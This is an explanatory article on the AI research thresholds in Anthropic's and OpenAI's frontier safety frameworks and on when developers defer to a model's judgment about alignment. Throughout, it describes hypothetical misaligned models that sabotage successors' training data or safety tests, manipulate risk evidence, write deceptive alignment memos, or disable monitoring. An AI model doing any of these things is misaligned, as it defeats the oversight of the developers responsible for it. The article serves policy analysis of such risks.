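# Automated AI research thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, and what they say about trusting AI with alignment

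## What are AI research thresholds, and what is deference to a model?

An AI research threshold is a level of capability at which an AI system could automate, or greatly speed up, the work of building better AI systems. Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Each company defines its own AI research threshold and safeguards.

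AI that does most AI research will also do most of the research on alignment, the effort to build systems whose goals and behaviour are the ones their developers intended. That work includes judging whether a model is misaligned and whether the tests used to decide this are any good. So the thresholds raise questions about both what models can do and when, if ever, people should trust a model's judgment about alignment in place of a human's.

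### How the frameworks work

METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and the first one followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

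The core of a framework is a conditional rule that if a model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a tripwire capability: a model could coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor store the model until it can. The rule is appealing partly because people who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on it, since those who think the danger is remote expect it to require little more than testing.

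The tests are approximate. Developers can't let volunteers build a real weapon, so they give models easier tasks, and they can act when a model comes near a threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels, in cybersecurity, and that was enough to start the process.

These documents change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its own policy in August 2026. The rule has also become less binding. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 and recast some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry.

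### Why AI research has a threshold of its own

A threshold for biological weapons describes a harm someone could do with the model. Automated AI research is harder to classify, because a faster training run does not itself injure anyone. Six of the twelve policies METR compared treat it as a threat in its own right, while Meta treats it as something that might improve a model's other abilities.

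The usual argument for a separate threshold starts with speed. Anthropic reasons that automated AI research alone could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. In the 2023 version of its framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned of a burst of gains that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react." Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months and spends six weeks testing each one. If AI labour makes research five times as fast, a new generation arrives about every five weeks, before the tests on the previous one are finished. The company can shorten the tests, hand them to AI as well, or slow down.

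*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because there is more work to check, and because researchers who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they would need to find errors in it. It can also narrow the gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, a company can watch them continuously in a way that human staff would not tolerate, and people freed from routine coding could spend the time on review, though Chan and colleagues concede that they could instead spend it on making models more capable. How fast this will happen is also disputed. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the record of an expert workshop run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus on whether AI progress is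 more likely to accelerate or to level off. It warns that new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works.

Speed would be a problem even if models behaved perfectly. The other reason for a separate threshold is that models may misbehave, and they increasingly shape their successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned model that works on AI research could tamper with the next model's training data, or sabotage the tests that would expose the result, so that each generation passes its faults to a more capable one. Anthropic concludes that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, its readers must consider that the models may have manipulated the key evidence.

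### Weights, safety cases and internal deployment

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model and can train away its refusal to help with dangerous requests, so theft undoes most other safeguards. In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues graded protection against theft on a scale from SL1 to SL5. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI site, SL1 keeps out amateurs, SL3 can withstand cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that is a nation state's priority target.

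A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. A case for letting a model answer customers' questions does not justify letting it rewrite training code. While models are weak, a developer can make a simple case by showing that the model could not do much damage if it tried, but this stops working as models improve.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often to build later models. It commonly begins before public release, so a rule that applies only from public release can come too late. It also happens on a large scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that recent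 high-profile incidents involved unreleased models.

### One verdict in three stages

Suppose a company has just trained a new model, the candidate, and wants to know whether its engineers can safely use it for research. The company already uses an older model, the examiner.

The company asks the examiner to run the tests. The examiner writes 4,000 scenarios that tempt the candidate to switch off its monitoring, runs them all, grades the transcripts and reports that the candidate never tried. So far the examiner has carried out a research task. A person can redo any part of it, and the results have no consequences until somebody draws a conclusion from them. But the task is not completely separate from the conclusion, because every grade is a small judgment about behaviour, and together the grades can determine what is concluded.

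Next the examiner writes a memo concluding that the results support internal use with ordinary monitoring, so it has now recommended a decision about alignment. The memo claims that the candidate behaved acceptably and, less obviously, that the scenarios were good enough to show it. A committee of people will decide, but the memo is likely to have some influence on them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work which found that AI suggestions can influence what people write and think even when they keep final approval.

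If the company's software gives engineers access to the candidate as soon as the memo arrives, the examiner's verdict plainly settles the decision. It also does so, less visibly, if the committee signs after reading only the memo. The committee formally makes the decision, but the best way to predict it would be to study the examiner. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay posted for comment, compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but a foreign power that wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war studies the vizier.

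Pistillo and colleagues similarly divide the handover of AI research into work, review and decision-making. They find that decision-making has been handed over the least, with people still making the consequential go/no-go calls as of November 2026. This finding covers who holds the authority, but not how often those people could have caught a bad recommendation, which is much harder to see from outside.

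### Deference

Deference to a model means accepting its judgment about alignment without a human check that could overturn it on independent grounds, meaning reasons that do not come from the model. In the example, these might be transcripts that a committee member has read, tests that people designed, or an outside reviewer's findings.

One can sometimes calculate how strong such a check is. Suppose the examiner wrongly graded 30 attempts as harmless. A committee member who reads 50 of the 4,000 transcripts, picked at random, has about a 31 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 30. To have a 95 percent chance, the member would need to read about 380. Both figures assume that the reader would recognise an attempt and that the scenarios were good. A more direct measure, which Pistillo and colleagues propose, is to plant flawed recommendations and count how many the people in charge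 reject. Having a second AI system review the first is not enough by itself, since it may share the first one's blind spots.

Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless", which seems slightly too strong. They cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision did more to verify the machine's output, so having to sign may well prompt some people to check. But if the person signs without checking, the model's output stands, and the company has deferred to the model by the definition above.

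Other writers use the word "deference" more broadly. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses it to mean having AIs do virtually all of the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The essay also allows for deference on individual tasks, which is closer to the narrow sense. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes between trusting AIs that could do serious harm if they chose to and letting them make the decisions. One reader objected that both are matters of degree that people will argue about as if they were events. The objection has some merit, but there is much less to argue about if the question is whether anyone could have reversed a particular decision for reasons of their own, though some cases will still be unclear.

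*Safety Cases* (2024) includes deference among the legitimate ways to argue that a system is safe. In such an argument, credible AI advisors assert that the system is safe. The advisors must be at least as competent as the humans who would otherwise decide, and they must consistently give their honest best judgment. According to *Safety Cases*, competence should be easy to verify by watching the advisors work. Trustworthiness needs a separate argument and is harder to establish, because a deceptive advisor could write the same memo as an honest one.

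### Silence, and what an explicit rule would contain

A company can defer to a model without having decided to. For example, a framework's only line on the subject might be "The safety committee approves internal deployment after reviewing an alignment assessment." This doesn't specify who or what writes the assessment, or whether the committee has to look at anything else. If a model writes the assessment and the committee signs it without reading it, or reads it without checking it, the committee has arguably followed the rule. This is an implicit deference policy, a rule that permits deference by not forbidding or regulating it.

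Whether a framework's silence about the judgment of models amounts to a policy of deference depends on what the rest of the document requires of the person who signs. The argument that it always does is based on incentives. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so a human check delays the work more as the other stages speed up, and a check that no rule protects will tend to weaken. But a framework can exclude deference without mentioning the judgment of models, for instance by requiring the committee to weigh evidence from an outside reviewer. A company may also not have considered the question yet, while its staff still check everything that matters.

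An explicit rule could be a flat ban. If it permits any deference at all, it would have to state five things:

1. Which decisions the model may settle. The company might let the examiner clear a minor update to a model already in use, and never a new generation.
2. On what evidence. The obvious candidate is the examiner's record on models whose faults researchers already know. This is a demanding test. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to tell production models from models that had deliberate misalignment training.
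3. Who grants the trust. This has to be a person or body that answers for the choice, and the examiner's own assessment of its reliability cannot be what persuades them.
4. What check remains. Deference removes the check on the individual verdict, but people can still audit a sample afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues would have independent auditors question the responsible staff, without AI help, on whether they understand the work they accepted.
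5. How the company withdraws trust. The rule needs a trigger, someone with the power to act on it, and a plan for the verdicts already given. If the examiner wrongly cleared the candidate in March and the company finds out in June, the candidate has had three months to work on its successor.

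## What does Anthropic require once AI can automate research?

Anthropic's policy has a single threshold for AI research, and crossing it triggers fairly few binding requirements. The company must have an outsider review its Risk Reports, its periodic public assessments of catastrophic risk, if it publishes them with important parts removed. It must also delay its models in two specific situations. The policy also lists measures Anthropic plans to take, such as logging all its critical AI development work, and stricter measures it recommends to every leading developer, such as protecting models against state-backed hackers. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't.

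These terms come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, which took effect on 8 July. It was still in force in November, when Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing.

### Two tests for the threshold

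The threshold formally covers systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where sudden progress might threaten international security, including AI, energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only whether models can do this in AI research, because they are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess.

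Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if it determines that its models pass either of two tests. One is a replacement test, which the models pass if they could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

If those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would meet the test. Anthropic could meet it without dismissing anyone, because the test is about what models can do. It is also demanding, since Anthropic would not meet it if there were a single essential kind of work that models couldn't do, such as choosing which research directions to pursue.

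For the acceleration test to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

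Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that automation is the cause. This low standard seems right, because it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes at a fast-growing company. Forecasts count as well as observations. As Zinner points out, benchmark results come in after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what went into it.

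### Why double the progress means 81 times and not 18

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly multiple. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The result is a ninefold "effective scale-up", meaning the new model is about as good as one trained with the old algorithms and nine times the computing power. Two such years give an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year. An 18-fold scale-up in one year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

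Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. With the same numbers, if AI tools made researchers twice as productive and this doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Computing power would still only triple, because the tools don't make chips arrive sooner. The total gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the baseline rate.

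To reach 81 without extra chips, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three times their usual rate of improvement. Even tripling researchers' productivity might not be enough if they have to test more ideas on the same computers. So a company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' output and still be well short of the threshold.

### What Anthropic plans to do itself

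Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. It details many of these plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose dated targets it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the May 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) thought it plausible that its systems could automate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to achieve most of the roadmap's goals by then.

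The first plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. In one project, Anthropic built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme precautions, including networks cut off from the outside. In May the company doubted that such networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" but had put little effort into the accompanying physical security.

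Another project built a way to check that an output came from a particular set of model weights. This could expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model after training. Anthropic now signs all its internal model traffic, and the system has detected one rare, harmless glitch. The company considers both projects broadly achieved. But its plan was to finish the research, which doesn't require reaching any particular level of security.

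Anthropic also wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development. It would use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from Claude's Constitution (the public document on how Anthropic wants its models to behave), and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. In May the target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic announced before then that it had met the threshold.

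Of Anthropic's plans, the most relevant to trust is to conduct systematic alignment assessments, which examine how a model behaves and what it is inclined to do. These are supposed to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and to include attempts to fool the auditing methods, for example by deliberately training a misaligned model and seeing whether the auditors notice.

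The roadmap used to say explicitly that Anthropic would assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public, but could finish the assessment "within a reasonable period" after deploying the model internally. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could allow temporary internal use in the meantime, and usually would.

Anthropic retired this goal in October 2026. It had tested its alignment arguments against misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The policy still commits Anthropic to alignment assessments, but the public goal that specified when and how to do them is gone. Anthropic is reconsidering which goals would be most useful.

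Anthropic had more success with its plan for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. It wanted its internal efforts to outdo those of outsiders who earn bounties for getting past the safeguards. It built an automated attacker and tested it on eight questions from its biological weapons bounties, against three generations of its filters. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is good evidence about one kind of filter, but little evidence about whether a model doing research inside the company can be trusted.

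Finally, Anthropic plans to report on all of this in Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. At a minimum, that includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using an internal model with significantly greater risks of this kind, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This partly closes the gap left by rules that apply only at public release, although the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when it starts using the model.

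Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would make the world almost as dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the Board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

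### What it recommends to the industry

Anthropic recommends arguments that a developer should be able to make, and leaves open exactly how to make them. Once AI can automate research, a developer should have a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. This probably requires security around SL4, the second-highest level on the RAND scale. Developers that have all joined a credible safety regime wouldn't need to guard against theft by each other.

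The developer should also be able to show that malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use its models to cause catastrophic harm. Staff often have less restricted tools than the public versions, and some staff could modify a model. Anthropic would therefore want developers to limit and monitor even their most privileged engineers and their chief executive. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of two people who approve the Risk Reports.

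Finally, there should be a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals, whether trained in deliberately or acquired by accident, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The evidence might come from restrictions on what models can access, code review, monitoring, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people. The analysis has to allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated it.

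Anthropic requires a milder version of this last argument at a separate, earlier threshold, which covers models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting consequences. A developer can start by arguing that its models aren't capable enough to do this, and add other evidence as that argument becomes harder to sustain. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this earlier standard but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk. This is a weaker expectation, because a company can lead the industry without having a good argument that its models are safe.

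Anthropic keeps its plans separate from its recommendations because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The strength of this argument depends on how much a careful company at the frontier improves the behaviour of the others, and on how much its own models add to the race.

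### What the label "highly capable" triggers

Anthropic's policy calls a model that crosses the AI research threshold "highly capable", and this label triggers the policy's binding requirements. Under one of these, Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation fully review any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the missing information would be so important to a reasonable safety researcher that someone reading the public version couldn't tell whether to agree with its conclusions.

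Anthropic requires external review only if the model is highly capable and its Risk Report is significantly redacted. In its table of plans, Anthropic says that Risk Reports at this threshold will be "subject to external review", with no exception for reports it publishes almost in full. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so strictly, a highly capable model with a lightly redacted report needs no outside reviewer. This may not matter much in practice, because a company with valuable research secrets will probably want to redact a lot. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

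Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments should cover the quality of the report's reasoning, any disagreements with its main claims, and whether the redactions were reasonable.

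Anthropic began trying external review before it was required to. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the August report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

Reviewers currently can't block or reverse Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. A reviewer who concluded that the company had wrongly trusted a model's account of its own safety could still do some good by embarrassing the company in public.

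The label also activates two commitments about competitors, which Anthropic sets out in an appendix:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
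- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. It will delay until it can.

Regardless of what its models can do, Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could copy it at similar cost. It won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

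These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, which is the case people tend to worry about most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but it hasn't committed to doing so. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing in private, so uncertainty will usually leave Anthropic free to continue.

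### How the threshold has changed

The original 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research, which it has since redefined four times.

| In force from | AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
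| March 2025 | AI R&D-4: AI can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. AI R&D-5: AI can dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress is double what it would be without AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI |

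In 2025 Anthropic split its threshold into an early one and a late one, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the late one, AI R&D-5, with a calculation like the one above but a higher baseline. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, algorithmic efficiency by 2.8 and improvements made after training by 3, for a combined factor of about 35. Squaring that gives roughly 1,000, the yearly scale-up that would count as dramatic acceleration. At that point Anthropic would need, at minimum, security able to protect its model weights from state-level attackers.

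At AI R&D-4, the main new requirement was an "affirmative case" about misalignment, which was effectively a safety case. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would present evidence of what the models could do and how well aligned they were, describe safeguards such as monitoring, and set out its overall reasoning. Anthropic also required security against non-state attackers, but noted that the danger at this level didn't generally depend on theft. Its concern was that AI systems would sabotage the company from within.

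Under this older policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule became awkward to apply as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report served much of the same purpose as an affirmative case, without Anthropic having to declare that it needed one.

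Two weeks later, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and removed AI R&D-4. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and slower studies finished only after better models had come out. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would require. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 security is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

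Anthropic decided against keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat their purpose. As a result, something like the affirmative case remains throughout the new policy, where nearly every recommendation is for a strong argument, but Anthropic is no longer required to make that case at a set level of capability. The company also now treats the AI research threshold as crossed only if it determines that it has been, so doubt no longer counts as crossing it.

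The February definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was close to the old AI R&D-5. Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. It said publicly that this didn't significantly change the policy's substance. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also introduced the replacement test and changed the baseline. It replaced a fixed historical period, which outsiders could at least estimate, with how fast AI would be improving without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

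In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross in two ways. First, it fixed a problem with the April comparison, which could be satisfied when AI only kept progress from slowing. Suppose progress used to run at nine times a year and would by now have slowed to three times without AI, but AI tools keep it at nine. Nine times a year is two triplings instead of one, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, even though progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes AI better at an ever faster rate, and here there is a good argument that the pace will stay the same. Second, the trend must now be one that "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

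The July change is reasonable if the danger is speed, but it is less convincing as a response to misalignment. In this example AI contributes half of all progress, so a misaligned model would have plenty of chances to corrupt its successors, and steady overall progress doesn't make that less likely. The separate threshold for sabotage covers some of this risk, but a model that reaches only that threshold isn't "highly capable", so it doesn't trigger the mandatory external review or the commitments to delay.

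### New steps outside the policy

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. This is Anthropic's most direct restriction on using AI to build AI, but it isn't in the policy. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will postpone it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

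In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes these as voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise. Until it does, it can presumably shorten the 14 days without the Board approval and public record that a policy change would need. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to the policy to preserve human control over the design and building of new frontier models, and that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude do that work safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

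## What does OpenAI require once AI can improve itself?

OpenAI has two thresholds for AI research, which it calls High and Critical. At High, the only specific safeguard it requires is strong security. At Critical, it must stop developing the model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI introduced many other precautions in 2026, including safety reviews before a model moves from training to use inside the company. But it applies these to its most advanced models in general and has not yet written them into its framework.

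Both thresholds come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI was still using version 2's levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement.

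### The two levels

The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

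The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a single category for model autonomy. OpenAI later gave self-improvement its own category because it could accelerate AI capabilities in a way that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. The company moved other kinds of autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to a list of topics for further research.

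A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its impact is as great as if each of OpenAI's researchers had gained a very capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The fixed 2024 baseline matters because researchers who already rely on AI tools might notice little difference from a slightly better one. Because the test measures impact, a model could pass it by being excellent at writing code, even if it were poor at having ideas.

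The Critical threshold is much higher. It describes a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and does so "sustainably for several months".

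OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company would go through two or three generations a year at the old pace and 13 at the new one. In Anthropic's example, doubling the speed means an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up in a year, so five times the speed would mean a scale-up of about 59,000-fold (9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9). The two companies use different baselines, but AI could probably speed up research enough to cross Anthropic's threshold while still falling far short of OpenAI's lagging indicator.

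The lagging indicator would also come too late to prevent much. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before the model met the test, which is more than a year's progress at the 2024 rate. The leading indicator is meant to warn earlier, but OpenAI doesn't specify which scientists the agent must outperform, or at what tasks and cost. Anthropic's replacement test at least specifies whose work the models must be able to do and how much they may cost.

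### What High requires

OpenAI's requirements at High differ between the three categories:

| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

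The security controls include encryption, strict limits on who can access models, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. OpenAI doesn't tie them to a level on the RAND scale.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for a model that is good at hacking but not for one that is good at AI research, which is odd. OpenAI worries that a model good at hacking could break out of its test environment or disable its monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. But a model that assists every researcher would also have many chances to tamper with its successors. The omission may not matter much as long as the same models are good at both. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was also at Critical in cybersecurity, so the stricter rules applied to it anyway.

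OpenAI seems to have designed High mainly as an early warning. It wrote that by the time a model reaches High, it would need to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security required at Critical. But it didn't say how it would measure that progress or what would happen if it fell short.

The framework also requires any system at High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment, so OpenAI's leaders could ask for more than security. OpenAI must publish information about these safeguards when it makes a major release. The framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for models at High or Critical in any category. It does so under long-range autonomy, a topic for further research that concerns the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction,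 so it is unclear whether a model without that ability would need the report.

### What "halt further development" means

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. These safeguards must work against malicious people inside and outside the company and against the model itself. OpenAI has not specified them for self-improvement, and until it does, its policy is to "halt further development". One reader noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

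OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra, the unreleased model behind its cybersecurity warning in August 2026, became Critical before that update. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. That month, OpenAI also reported pausing some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

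OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was Critical. It also described the safeguards such a model needs and announced that Astra's were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by slowing down, but it never halted all development of Astra. This is arguably consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI had specified them by the time it officially made the designation. But if a company can write the missing standard itself, in a blog post, and decide on the same day that it has met it, the halt requirement is a fairly weak constraint, and its effect depends on how demanding the new standard is.

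That standard would be harder to write for self-improvement. OpenAI could test Astra's safeguards by checking whether it refused requests for help with hacking, which it did 91.5 percent of the time in one set of tests. Refusals are much less relevant when the user is OpenAI and the dangerous activity is AI research, which is its normal business. The company would have to show that people could keep up with research that moved five times as fast and would notice if the model was corrupting it.

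OpenAI has since taken a position that goes beyond the framework. In September it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It also said that whether to proceed should depend on "informed democratic choices", while Version 2 of the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

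### How OpenAI might show that a misaligned model is safe enough

An appendix to the framework lists five claims OpenAI could use to argue that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm, along with possible safeguards and tests. The claims are examples for models at the High threshold, and OpenAI doesn't commit to using any particular one. OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm, but one good claim may be enough for each route.

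The simplest claim is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. To support it, OpenAI tests whether the model could carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and doesn't have to build a safeguard. A model that only helps with bits of code might be unable to do this, but OpenAI can't make this argument for a model that can run a research project alone.

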